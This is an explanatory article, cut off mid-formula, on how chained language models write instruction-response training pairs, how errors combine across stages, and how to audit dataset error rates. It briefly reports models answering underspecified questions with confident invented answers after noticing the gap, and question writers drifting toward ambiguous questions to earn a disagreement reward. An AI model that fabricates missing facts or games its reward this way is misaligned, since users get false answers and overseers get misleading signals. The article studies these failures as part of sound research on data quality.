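# Mismatched training pairs when one model writes the instructions and another writes the responses

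## How chained models make training pairs, and how the pairs go wrong

An instruction-response pair is a training example for a language model, made up of a question or task, any text the task needs, and the response an assistant should give. After a model has learned to continue raw text, developers train it on thousands or millions of these pairs so that it answers requests. Other language models now write many of the pairs, often in a chain. One model, the instruction writer, produces the task, another, the response writer, produces the target response, and a third may check the result. An error by any of them can cause a mismatch, which is a pair whose response is not a correct or acceptable answer to its instruction, whether the fault is in the instruction or the response. The error rate of a dataset is the share of its pairs that are mismatches.

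### What training does with a pair

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how a model behaves before this kind of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B gave the right name, then rambled about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

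The first of those later stages is supervised fine-tuning. The model in training, called the student, sees the instruction, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the target response more probable. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) gives the standard objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{s} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_1$ to $y_s$ are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the target response, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the student gives each token after the ones before it. Training lowers the sum. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Unlikely responses therefore change the student more than likely ones, and the formula has no term for whether a response is true.

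The training loss usually excludes the instruction's own tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the student should learn to respond, and that predicting the user's question wastes training signal. So the student learns little from a clumsy instruction by itself, but it does learn to answer that instruction with whatever response came with it.

The same chains can also supply data for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the student writes its own answers and earns a reward when they match a stored reference answer or pass a test. If the reference answer is wrong, the student earns a reward for giving the same wrong answer.

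Developers have models write the pairs mostly to save money and time. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) attributes the success of model-written data at this stage to how easily large amounts can be made for a narrow purpose, where human annotation is costly or slow. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared the two at equal spending for a related kind of data, in which each example marks one response as better than another. Synthetic data led at small budgets, but human data caught up on helpfulness at larger ones, though not on summarization.

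### Which comes first, the instruction or the response

In the most familiar arrangement, one model writes the instruction and a different model then answers it. In *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3-mini wrote programming-contest tasks, two other reasoning models wrote solutions, and one of those two also wrote test inputs. This arrangement is weak because the instruction writer never has to solve the tasks it writes. It can leave out a number or impose two conditions that no program could satisfy together, and the text will still read like a task.

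Wu and colleagues tried to catch such cases by giving every task to GPT-5 and dropping the roughly 36.9% on which it passed no tests. They reasoned that if such a capable model fails a task completely, the task is probably ambiguous or underspecified. That seems plausible for many of the dropped tasks, but some may have been sound. The expected test outputs came from a majority vote among model-written solutions, so if the vote was wrong on every test for a task, even a correct solution would have passed none.

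The choice of response writer also matters, and a stronger model isn't always a better teacher. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained students on identical questions with answers from different models. Kimi-K3 scored highest of the teachers on the benchmark CL-bench (27.0), but its student scored lowest of the students (19.7). The best student (22.8) was trained on answers from Qwen3.8-2.4T, a mid-ranked teacher (23.9).

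Pairs can also be made in reverse order, by treating part of an existing document as the response and having a model write an instruction that the document answers. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) made more than a billion pairs this way in *FineInstructions*. They collected about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines and forums, and turned about 18 million of them into templates by replacing specific details with labelled blanks. For each web document, a retrieval model finds six templates that the document might fill. A small language model then fills the blanks and marks the passages to copy as the answer. At least 80% of the answer must be text from the document. Finally, a language model acting as a judge scores each pair from 1 to 5, and they keep the pairs that score 4 or more.

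A response writer that copies from a human-written page has less room to invent, but the response fits the instruction less well because the page's author was not answering it. In one sample pair from Patel and colleagues, the instruction asks for guidelines on writing a medical note, and the response ends by saying that six elements are needed, without naming any. In another, the instruction asks what effects diabetes has. The response covers gum disease, dry mouth and lost teeth because the source was a mailing-list argument about flossing, and it keeps the source's misspellings. Patel and colleagues also report that complex templates are hard to match to a document and fill. To discourage forced fits, they included some examples, about 5% of the total, that teach the small model to return nothing when the template and document don't match.

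Document-first generation can cause two other mistakes. First, the instruction may make sense only alongside its source document. Patel and colleagues criticize earlier methods for producing questions like "What club does Helen like?". Second, every question comes from a passage that answers it, so the student model is never trained on unanswerable questions. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes a dataset built from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, warns that such data teaches a model always to answer. The dataset counters this by having 20% of its rows aim for a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

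A third option is to have one model write both the instructions and the responses. Chat models learn from text in which a fixed marker opens the user's turn. In *MAGPIE*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fed a model only that marker, and the model continued with what usually follows, a user's request. They then sent the request back to the same model for an answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced three million pairs at about $0.12 per thousand, and the 70B version produced one million at about $1.10 per thousand. The method takes two calls to the model, though people sometimes describe it as a single pass. Xu and colleagues recommend more randomness in the first call, for variety, than in the second, for accuracy.

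Alpaca, a 2023 dataset of 52,000 pairs, comes closer to a true single pass. *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) reports that Alpaca's makers showed OpenAI's text-davinci-003 a few example pairs and asked for a complete new one, following a method called Self-Instruct. A model that writes the instruction, input and response together can put a placeholder where the input belongs and then continue as if the input were there, and Alpaca has many pairs like that.

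When one model writes both the instructions and the responses, a misunderstanding in an instruction will probably recur in the response. This is the most likely problem with using one model for both roles. The model can also confuse the roles. When Xu and colleagues extended the method to longer conversations, the model occasionally failed to stay in the user's role, especially the 8B version.

### One pair through a three-stage chain

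In an invented example, the instruction writer should ask, "A ferry leaves at 9:40 and the crossing takes 46 minutes. When does it arrive?" The response writer should answer 10:26, and the checker should pass the pair.

Suppose the instruction writer leaves out the departure time. The question now has no answer, but the response writer may well give one, for example by assuming a 9:00 departure and answering 9:46. The arithmetic is correct, so a checker that redoes it under the same assumption will pass the answer, and the student will be trained to make up missing departure times.

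The response writer can also make a mistake when the instruction is complete. It might give the wrong arrival time, 10:16, or explain how to add minutes to a clock time without ever giving the arrival time. A competent checker has a fair chance of catching either mistake, since the instruction contains everything the checker needs.

Finally, both writers may be correct while the checker makes a mistake. If it miscounts past the hour and rejects 10:26, the dataset loses a good pair. That lowers coverage, the share of generated instructions that survive filtering, but adds no mismatch. A checker that rewrites answers can add one. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses a labelling prompt that instructs the model to treat the candidate answer as a draft and replace it if it is wrong. The replacement becomes the training target, so a miscount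 that changed 10:26 to 10:36 would turn a sound pair into a mismatched one. The prompt also requires a true-or-false verdict, a final answer and a short reason, but has no separate field for reporting a broken instruction.

Real chains have faults at each of these points. Human auditors checked 150 of the fine-tuning tasks from Wu and colleagues' chain and found that 90.0% of the tasks were well defined, 87.3% of the chosen solutions were correct, and 87.3% of the expected test outputs were correct.

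### Where the fault lies

Sorting mismatches by where the fault began is useful because the same bad response can have quite different causes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues, who built their collection to test automatic error detectors, instead sorted errors by what an annotator can see in the text. Their experts examined three instruction datasets, of which only Alpaca was model-written, and arrived at six categories. The table compares the two schemes. Its examples come from Alpaca, except for the formatting fault, which comes from a dataset that people assembled, and the checker's fault, which is illustrated by the invented ferry.

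| Where the fault lies | Example | Donkii category |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible or underspecified instruction | "Sort the following 10 fruits into three categories", with no categories named; the response makes up three groups | Underspecified input |
| Unsuitable input | A request to identify a bird, with a placeholder where the picture should be; the response names a Western Great Egret | Model-modality mismatch |
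| Unsuitable input | A request for a tweet about an article, where the input is only the words "The article"; the response reports 63 rescued bears | Underspecified input |
| Response ignores the instruction | A request for the average of some numbers; the response is code that would calculate one | Incorrect output |
| Response follows the instruction but is wrong | The average of 10, 12 and 15 comes out as 12.67 (it is 12.33) | Factual knowledge and mathematics |
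| Checker accepts or rejects wrongly | 10:26 becomes 10:36 | None |
| Often no mismatch | A good essay on public transport, with "No input required." in the input field | Noise |
| Often no mismatch | Words run together, as in "togotothe tidepool" | Formatting |

The last two rows matter to anyone who uses Donkii's numbers. Weber-Genzel and colleagues sampled 300 Alpaca pairs that volunteers had already altered or removed, and agreed on an error in 146. Of those, 77 were noise, 29 needed pictures, tables or web access, 14 had factual or arithmetic errors, 13 had incorrect output, and 13 had underspecified input. Noise, the largest group, may leave the response acceptable.

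The modality category also depends on what the models can do. Weber-Genzel and colleagues assumed a text-only student with no tools, but many current models can read images and browse the web, so a request to summarize a linked article is no longer necessarily impossible. If the model that wrote the response had no browser, however, the summary is invented and the pair is mismatched.

Faults in the instruction are the easiest to miss. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes an ambiguous request, whose competing readings are visible in the text, from an underspecified one, which poses its problem clearly but omits a fact needed to solve it, and nothing in the text shows that the fact is missing. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found that complete prompts beat underspecified ones by 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points across mathematics,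 medical questions and coding, and that automatic prompt optimization did not close the gap. A data chain usually has no user to ask for the missing fact, so a better response writer can at most notice that it is missing.

Models often answer a question even after noticing that it lacks necessary information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an under-specified question as one whose context does not support exactly one valid answer. (This definition suits questions with a single answer, not open-ended requests such as one for a poem.) The tested models, both open and closed, declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of such questions. After extra training on questions with missing premises, one Qwen3 model recognized the gap in 77.8% of cases but abstained in 63.6%. When it recognized the gap but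 did not abstain, it noted the problem in its reasoning trace (the written steps before the final answer) and answered anyway. A response writer that does this pairs a broken instruction with a confident but false answer.

### Weak responses, and refusals that are right

*Mimir* (2026) lists factually incorrect, irrelevant and badly formatted answers together as flaws of existing instruction datasets, but anyone counting mismatches has to separate them. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) makes a workable distinction by using one repair prompt for responses that omit the direct answer and another for responses that include it among redundant material. Of these, only the first kind is a mismatch. Four paragraphs on tides that end with the answer, 10:26, are a weak response that will teach the student to ramble, but they do answer the question.

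Weber-Genzel and colleagues also told their annotators to be lenient. Two versions of a pair counted as equal if they differed only in formatting, if the annotator's preference was strongly subjective, or if both responses could pass as correct. For example, "Blinding Lights" passes as the most popular song released in 2020 because popularity can be measured in several ways, but "The Box" fails because it came out in 2019. The diabetes answer about teeth falls somewhere in between because it is true but far from complete. Careful annotators could disagree about it, and a dataset's measured error rate depends on how they settle such cases.

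By the same standard, a polite refusal can be the correct response. *RefusalBench* (2025) includes the question "Who stole the data?" with a context that reports a theft but doesn't identify the thief, and the correct output is a refusal because information is missing. Weber-Genzel and colleagues argue that a model should ask the user for the missing input when a task is underspecified. The bird pair would be sound if the response said that no picture had arrived and asked for one. Gu and colleagues deliberately include such pairs in their fine-tuning data, where the target response to an underspecified question states that the question is unanswerable and abstains.

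A refusal to answer the complete ferry question, however, is a mismatch. In the reinforcement learning that follows, Gu and colleagues give needless abstention a task reward of −1, lower than the 0 they give a wrong answer. Whether a refusal belongs in the data depends on the instruction, so a filter that deletes every response beginning with an apology will remove the honest reply about the missing bird and keep the answer about the egret.

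## How errors add up from one model to the next

The share of sound pairs in a dataset is the share of sound instructions multiplied by the response writer's accuracy on those instructions. If 90% of the instructions are sound and the response writer answers 80% of those correctly, 72% of the pairs are sound. Using the response writer's accuracy over the whole dataset instead would usually give too low a result, because broken instructions have already lowered that accuracy.

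A longer chain follows the same rule. Write $S_i$ for the event that stage $i$ does its part correctly. Then

$$P(S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_k) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\cdots P(S_k \mid S_1, \dots, S_{k-1})$$

The share of records that every stage gets right is the product of the stages' success rates, each measured on the records that all earlier stages got right. If each of ten stages has a rate of 90%, about 35% of the records ($0.9^{10}$) are still correct at the end. Audits usually report each stage's overall success rate instead, and multiplying those rates works only if the stages err independently.

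### Self-Instruct and its 200 records

The dataset that inspired Alpaca shows how far off a calculation that assumes independent errors can be. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write its own training data in four steps, starting from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written.

1. GPT-3 reads eight instructions, six by humans and two that it generated earlier, and writes new ones.
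2. It decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. It writes an input and an output. For most tasks the input comes first. For classification tasks GPT-3 writes the label first and then an input to match, because the usual order gave lopsided data (a task about spotting grammar errors got mostly grammatical sentences).
4. Simple rules discard instructions that overlap too much with existing ones or mention things like images and graphs. They also discard duplicate records, outputs that repeat the input, and inputs that appear with two different outputs.

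None of these rules tests whether an output is right. The process left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 input-output examples.

One author then checked 200 records. The instruction described a valid task in 92%, the input was appropriate in 79%, and the output was a correct and acceptable response in 58%. All three fields were valid in 54%. With only 200 records, that last figure has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way, and a second annotator might have judged some records differently.

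If the three kinds of error were independent, $0.92 \times 0.79 \times 0.58$, or about 42%, of the records would be fully valid. That would be 84 records, but the actual count was 108, so the errors tend to occur in the same records. Some of this overlap follows from the question the annotator answered, since an output can hardly be an acceptable response to an input that makes no sense.

Wang and colleagues do not report how many records had both a sound instruction and a suitable input, but their totals fix a range. Sixteen records had a bad instruction and 42 had a bad input. If the 16 all fall among the 42, then 158 records were sound up to that point, and if the two groups don't overlap, 142 were. The output was therefore right in 108 of 158 to 108 of 142 such records, or 68% to 76%. The rest follows by subtraction:

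| | Output acceptable | Output not acceptable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and input both sound | 108 | 34 to 50 | 142 to 158 |
| Instruction or input faulty | 8 | 34 to 50 | 42 to 58 |
| All | 116 | 84 | 200 |

When the instruction or input was faulty, the output was acceptable only 14% to 19% of the time. But 40% to 60% of the bad outputs followed a good instruction and input, so fixing the instructions and inputs would not have prevented them.

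### What a better response writer could and couldn't fix

Wang and colleagues also tried the opposite repair. They kept every instruction and input but had a stronger model, OpenAI's InstructGPT (text-davinci-003), write new outputs, so the process now used two models instead of one. When people rated the results on 252 new tasks, the student trained on the new outputs beat the one trained on the original outputs by 10%.

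The rewriting did not change the faulty instructions and inputs. Even if InstructGPT had answered every sound task correctly, the share of fully valid records could have risen from 54% to a maximum of between 71% and 79%. Wang and colleagues did not audit the new outputs, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from fewer mistakes. InstructGPT had learned from human feedback, and the student may also have picked up its fuller or clearer style.

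The original data was useful despite its errors. Training on it raised GPT-3's score for word overlap with the reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unseen tasks. Adding more of it helped less and less, and the human ratings almost levelled off after about 16,000 instructions.

### Limits that hold without independence

Suppose an audit gives only one error rate per stage. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, give bounds on the total that need no assumption about how the errors overlap. They study models that answer the parts of a problem, after which a rule or a model combines the answers into a training target. If part $i$ is wrong in a share $e_i$ of the records, and any wrong part spoils the result, the share of spoiled records $e$ satisfies

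$$\max_i e_i \;\le\; e \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i e_i\Big)$$

The share of records with an error is lowest when the parts all make their errors on the same records, and highest when no two errors fall on the same record. With ten parts that are each 90% accurate, between 0% and 90% of the results can be right.

Self-Instruct's three fields had error rates of 8%, 21% and 42%, so the share of records with at least one error could be anywhere from 42% to 71%. It was 46%, so the errors overlapped almost as much as possible. Wu and colleagues' audit of their programming-contest chain found success rates of 90.0%, 87.3% and 87.3%, so between 64.6% and 87.3% of the records could be entirely correct. An auditor who keeps all the verdicts for each record together can count the entirely correct records directly.

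Error rates with different denominators can't be combined. *AffToM* (2026) describes a dataset of questions about what people in videos think and feel, produced by a chain of six model-based agents. It reports errors of 3.67% in extracting events, 5.22% in describing characters' mental states and 7.41% in building the questions. Multiplying the three success rates, which gives about 85%, doesn't give the share of sound questions, because the rates are for individual checked positions in 20 sampled runs, such as one character's identity or one step in a chain of beliefs, and a single question can depend on many positions. If a question needed twenty positions at 5% error each, and the errors were independent, only 36% of the questions would be free of error. Each stage also does a different job, so the rising rates don't prove that errors pass down the chain.

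Combining measurements from different judges is risky for a similar reason. In *Ada-Instruct* (Cui and Wang, 2023), a small fine-tuned model wrote programming tasks and GPT-3.5 wrote the solutions. ChatGPT rated 80.5% of a sample of the tasks as coherent, and 46.9% of the finished pairs passed their tests. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that about 58% of the coherent tasks got a correct solution. The 58% is a rough guess at best, because ChatGPT accepted only 93.0% of the real benchmark tasks that Cui and Wang showed it for comparison, and GPT-3.5 also wrote the tests, so a wrong test could fail a correct program.

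### When a later stage repairs a fault, or a join creates one

The multiplication rule counts every pair with a faulty instruction as lost. That is slightly too strict, because a response writer can give an acceptable reply to a broken instruction, for example by saying what is missing. With $q$ for the share of sound instructions (including any input), $r$ for the share of right responses among them, and $s$ for the share of faulty instructions that still get an acceptable reply, the full version is

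$$P(\text{sound pair}) = qr + (1-q)s$$

In Self-Instruct, 54% of records had no fault, and another 4% had a fault elsewhere but an output that the annotator accepted. The annotator therefore accepted 58% of outputs. This puts the error rate, measured as the share of mismatched pairs, at 42%, compared with the 46% of records that had some fault.

The second term will usually stay small because, as Gu and colleagues found, models answer most under-specified questions anyway. If one instruction in ten lacks a necessary fact and the response writer points this out a third of the time, that saves about three pairs in a hundred. A chain that sends such replies back to the instruction writer could save more.

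Errors can also arise when outputs are combined, even if every model did its part correctly. Shin and colleagues taught a small model to add long numbers by splitting them into blocks. To add 1160 and 2245, it adds 11 and 22 to get 33, then 60 and 45 to get 105. Both sums are right, but joining them gives 33105 instead of 3405. Better arithmetic would not remove this error. The equivalent in an instruction chain would be a script that drops the input field or attaches a response to the wrong task. Shin and colleagues' upper bound on the total error is the error of the parts plus the error of the joining rule.

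### What makes errors cluster or spread

A vague instruction tends to produce a bad response, so errors cluster in the same training pairs. Difficulty can also make errors cluster. Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026), in *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, collected problems that Llama-3.3-70B failed on all five attempts. A second model suggested which weak skills might explain the failures, and Llama then wrote new problems that needed those skills. It wrote more flawed problems in the areas where it was weakest.

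Fu and colleagues removed the flawed problems and had stronger models supply the answers. Llama solved 45% of the remaining problems about modular arithmetic and divisibility, compared with 77% on the standard MATH benchmark. Each set had only 20 problems, so one problem moves the figure by five points. Still, a drop of that size matters for the multiplication rule, because aiming at hard material lowers both factors. Fewer instructions are sound, and a response writer of the same strength gets fewer of the sound ones right.

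Using a stronger model to write the instructions fixes only the first factor. Fu and colleagues observed that more capable models wrote substantially harder problems from the same kind of prompt. A weaker response writer will then fail on many valid instructions. Its errors fall on records that the first stage got right, so the total error rate moves closer to the sum of the two models' error rates.

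In several chains, most errors seem to arise at the answering step. *SAGE* (2026) describes a model that writes questions requiring several document searches, along with their answers. When a separate search agent reached a different answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash attributed about 20% of the cases to the question writer's errors and 7% to ambiguous questions. Most of the rest came from the agent's failures in searching or reasoning. These failures did not harm the data because the question writer had supplied the target answer, but in a chain where the second model's answer becomes the target, each would create a mismatched pair. Shin and colleagues saw something similar when models answered a question in two to four linked steps, feeding each answer into the next. In the first round, 45% of the final answers were right for a 2-billion-parameter model and 65% for a 9-billion-parameter one, and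 most of the errors arose at the last step.

Models can also make the same mistake because they share a misconception. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often, though on the second leaderboard each factor added only about seven percentage points. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when nothing else connected them.

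Two 2026 papers weaken the common advice to take the response writer or checker from a different model family. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear family effect among 15 small models that estimated rough quantities. The models tended to miss on the same items in the same direction, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.83 depending on the method. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that when models failed a question on a test of Colombian law, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Changing families is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, but the errors of two models from different companies are far from independent.

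All three studies gave the models fixed questions instead of having one model write questions for another to answer. The size of the effect in an actual chain is therefore a guess, though its direction is easier to predict. For given error rates at each stage, errors that the models share spoil fewer pairs than unrelated errors would, but they are harder to catch because a second model with the same misconception will miss them.

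### Repeated rounds

Many chains run in a loop, with the output of one round going into the next. In the mildest kind, generated tasks serve as examples in later prompts. Suppose an instruction has a probability $b$ of being flawed when all its examples are sound, a share $g$ of the examples are generated, and flaws carry over from them with strength $c$. The flawed share $f$ then changes from round to round as

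$$f_{t+1} = b + c\,g\,f_t$$

and settles at $b/(1-cg)$ if $cg$ is below 1. This is a deliberately simple model, but it shows why the human examples in Self-Instruct matter. Two of the eight examples are generated, so $g$ is 0.25, and even if every flaw carried over in full ($c=1$) the flawed share would settle at only a third above $b$. With nothing but generated examples it would grow by $b$ every round until everything was flawed. Self-Instruct had a second protection in that GPT-3 always saw the original human tasks when it wrote inputs and outputs, so a wrong output never became an example. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) applies the same idea to a newer kind of loop by keeping human-written examples in the question writer's prompt.

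In the newer loops, the models also train on what they generate. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model and train the first to write mathematics questions and the second to answer them. For each question the second model gives ten answers, and the most common one becomes the reference answer. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of the ten that agree with it, the question writer earns

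$$1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

before a deduction for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when only half the answers agree. The loop keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, so it selects the ones whose reference answers are least certain, apart from those with almost no agreement.

Huang and colleagues treated GPT-4o's answers as correct and found that 79% of the reference answers were right after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. The answering model still improved over those rounds, despite learning from some of its own mistakes. Its accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 48% before training to 61% after the third round. The reference answers became less accurate because the questions got harder faster than the model improved. (GPT-4o presumably makes more mistakes on harder questions too, so the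 true decline may be smaller.) *VisPlay* (2025) reports the same pattern for questions about images. The estimated accuracy of the reference answers fell from 72% to 61%, while the answering model's accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 44% to 49%.

The average mathematics score of the 4-billion-parameter version of R-Zero rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter version peaked after the first round. Wrong reference answers are a plausible cause of the decline, but Huang and colleagues describe it only as an instability in the loop.

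Rewarding disagreement can also reward ambiguous questions, since they split the answers just as hard ones do. *RISE* (2026) warns that a question writer rewarded this way may drift towards meaningless questions that only look difficult. Its remedy is a supervisor that checks whether each question is well formed and answerable from the image. But the supervisor shares its parameters with the model that answers the questions, so it probably shares that model's misreadings.

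Reference answers don't necessarily get worse as questions get harder. In *D²Evo* (2026), the question writer works from existing "anchor" questions. Over three rounds its questions became harder, yet the majority answers agreed with GPT-5.2's in 64.5%, then 70.8%, then 76.5% of cases. The final-round model answered all three sets, so the improvement must come from the questions, and the reference answers available during each round may not have improved as much. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) has no question writer. It labels an existing pool of questions, moving gradually towards the harder ones, and its labels also became more accurate from round to round.

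A model's starting accuracy can matter a great deal. Shin and colleagues had models find routes through a row of connected rooms, adding one room per round and building each new training target from the model's routes through smaller pieces. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on 2 to 13 rooms after twelve rounds, while one that started at 79.9% averaged 19.4%. In their addition task, the faulty joining rule limited accuracy on numbers of 8 to 23 digits to 33.5% after eight rounds. When they discarded the sums where a carry crossed between blocks, accuracy reached 93.7%.

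## Measuring the error rate, and the rates found in published datasets

Estimating how errors combine requires measured error rates, which come from having people read a sample of the pairs. Published audits measure such different things that two datasets with the same reported rate can differ a lot in quality, so a rate can be interpreted only alongside the method used to measure it.

### What to ask about each pair

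The annotators need a rubric, a fixed list of questions to answer about every pair. In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) asked three questions about their dataset: whether the instruction is logical and can be carried out, whether the input matches the task the instruction describes, and whether the output is correct given the instruction and input. Separate answers show which generation step needs work. It is best to answer all three questions for every pair, even when the instruction is broken, because otherwise nobody can tell how often the errors occur together.

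An audit should also ask a fourth question, whether the response is acceptable for the instruction and input as they stand, because a faulty record isn't always a mismatch. For example, in *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) count a record from a cleaned version of Alpaca as an error. Its instruction asks for a description of a missing photo, and the response points out that the photo is missing and asks the user for details. With the fourth question, an audit can report both the share of faulty records and the share of mismatches.

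Careful readers still miss errors. In one record from Unnatural Instructions, the task is to identify the country each clue refers to, given a list of countries and their capitals. The input has no list, only a clue about a capital city on two continents, and the output is Istanbul, Turkey. Honovich and colleagues marked the record incorrect because the list was missing, but added that the output does correspond with the clue, overlooking that Turkey's capital is Ankara.

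Agent tasks, which take many steps and use tools, need a longer rubric. *QUEST* (2026) describes an audit of 100 research tasks with definite answers. Ten annotators checked the question, every item in the grading scheme, the program that applies the scheme and the final answer. A separate comparison of 110 grading-program verdicts with human verdicts found two errors, both wrong answers that the program had accepted.

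The rate also depends on what counts as one unit. *Agent-R²* (2026), which builds office-style tasks from real source material, reports that 99.8% of its grading items were valid in a sample of 100 tasks. Two items were wrong, which implies roughly a thousand items in total, so up to 2% of the tasks could contain a bad one. The gap in percentage points is larger for the programming chain of Wu and colleagues. They tested it on 500 human-written problems with trustworthy tests and report a 7.85% error rate for the chosen solutions, which is the average share of tests failed. However, 15% of the solutions failed at least one test. This is the relevant figure for a training pair, since a program that fails on some inputs is a wrong answer to the task.

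### Drawing the sample

The pairs have to come from the dataset at random. The first 200 records, or the 200 that looked odd to somebody, give a rate for those records only. Auditors usually also want a rate for each type of task, so they sample at random within each type and then combine the results:

$$\hat e = \sum_h W_h\,\hat e_h$$

Here $W_h$ is the share of the whole dataset that belongs to type $h$, and $\hat e_h$ is the error rate in the sample from that type.

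Leaving out the weights can make the estimated error rate badly wrong. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes model-written labels for products in online shops. An expert reviewed 400 labels on which the generating chain agreed with the majority of a panel of models. The panel was unanimous on 100 of them and split on 300. The expert overturned 12 labels, or 3.0% of the sample, and all 12 came from the split group, where the rate was 4%. The 3.0% depends on the one-to-three mix in the sample. If unanimous cases made up 80% of the labels, the combined rate would be $0.8 \times 0\% + 0.2 \times 4\%$, or 0.8%.

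A single overall rate can also hide the fact that most examples of one type are bad. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) reports that native speakers accepted 73.1% of the translated test questions that had passed an automatic check. Validity was 95.9% in Nepali and 46.6% in Tamil. These were benchmark questions, but a multilingual training set could easily have the same problem, and someone who needs a Tamil model would learn little from an average across languages.

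After drawing a random sample, an auditor can check whether it resembles the full dataset. For the text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD, where 68 of 200 sampled tasks were wrong, *SALUS* (2026) compared the sample's mix of difficulty levels and databases with that of the full set and found no significant difference. This kind of check can reveal an unrepresentative sample, but only on the features compared, and it can't correct for sampling that wasn't random.

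The measured error rate also depends on where in the pipeline the auditor samples. Pairs drawn after the last filter show what the student model will train on. A second sample, drawn before that filter, shows what the filter removed, including good pairs. Most published rates are for filtered data.

### Two annotators, and how far they agree

Two people should label each pair without seeing each other's labels. *QUEST* had all its annotators label a small shared set first, which is an easy way to find out whether they interpret the rubric differently.

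Reports usually give the share of pairs on which the annotators agreed, but they would agree on some by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned verdicts at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *FormalRx* (2026), which concerns errors in translating mathematics into formal language, reports 94.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.895 for one of its labelling tasks. Those figures imply that the agreement expected by chance was about 50%.

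The same raw agreement can be much less impressive when errors are rare. Suppose each annotator passes 95% of the pairs. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so if they agree on 94%, kappa is only about 0.37. Both annotators flag the same 2% of the pairs, and each flags another 3% that the other passed. Three-quarters of the flagged pairs are therefore in dispute, and the error rate is 2% or 8% depending on whether a pair needs two flags or one to count as an error.

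Unsure verdicts also need a rule for how to count them. The *SynthAVE* expert was unsure about six labels, which are not counted as errors in the 3.0% rate. Counting them would raise the rate to 4.5%. Publishing the number of unsure verdicts lets readers calculate both rates.

### The interval around the rate

A sample gives only an estimate. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ records, the usual 95% interval is

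$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Honovich and colleagues found 113 of 200 records correct, or 56.5%. The 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.565 \times 0.435 / 200}$, or 0.069, which puts the correct share of the dataset between about 50% and 63%. The share of faulty records is 43.5%, with an interval of 37% to 50%. Self-Instruct found 54% of records fully valid, also in a sample of 200. That falls within the 50% to 63% range, so these two audits give no reason to think either dataset is cleaner.

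Halving the margin of error requires four times as many records. At an error rate near 10%, a margin of three percentage points requires about 385 records. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares three tool-use datasets using 100 hand-labelled examples from each. With samples that small, the margin can be as wide as ten points, so only large differences between the datasets are detectable.

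The simple formula works badly for small samples and for rates near zero. Wilson's interval, which most statistics software offers, works better in both cases. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) uses it for a sample in which 11 of 40 answers contained a clearly false claim, a rate of 27.5% with an interval from 16% to 43%. When a sample contains no errors, the simple formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. A dataset with a true error rate of 3% would still produce an error-free sample of 100 about one time in twenty, so *SynthAVE*'s finding of no errors in 100 unanimous labels is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%.

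None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by the annotators. If the rubric omits a kind of error, annotators following it will not count that error, however large the sample.

### Correcting a count made by a judge model

Reading thousands of pairs is expensive, so many audits use a judge model instead, and its mistakes distort the rate. If the true error rate is $e$, the judge flags most of the wrong pairs and some of the right ones:

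$$f = s_e\,e + (1 - s_p)(1 - e)$$

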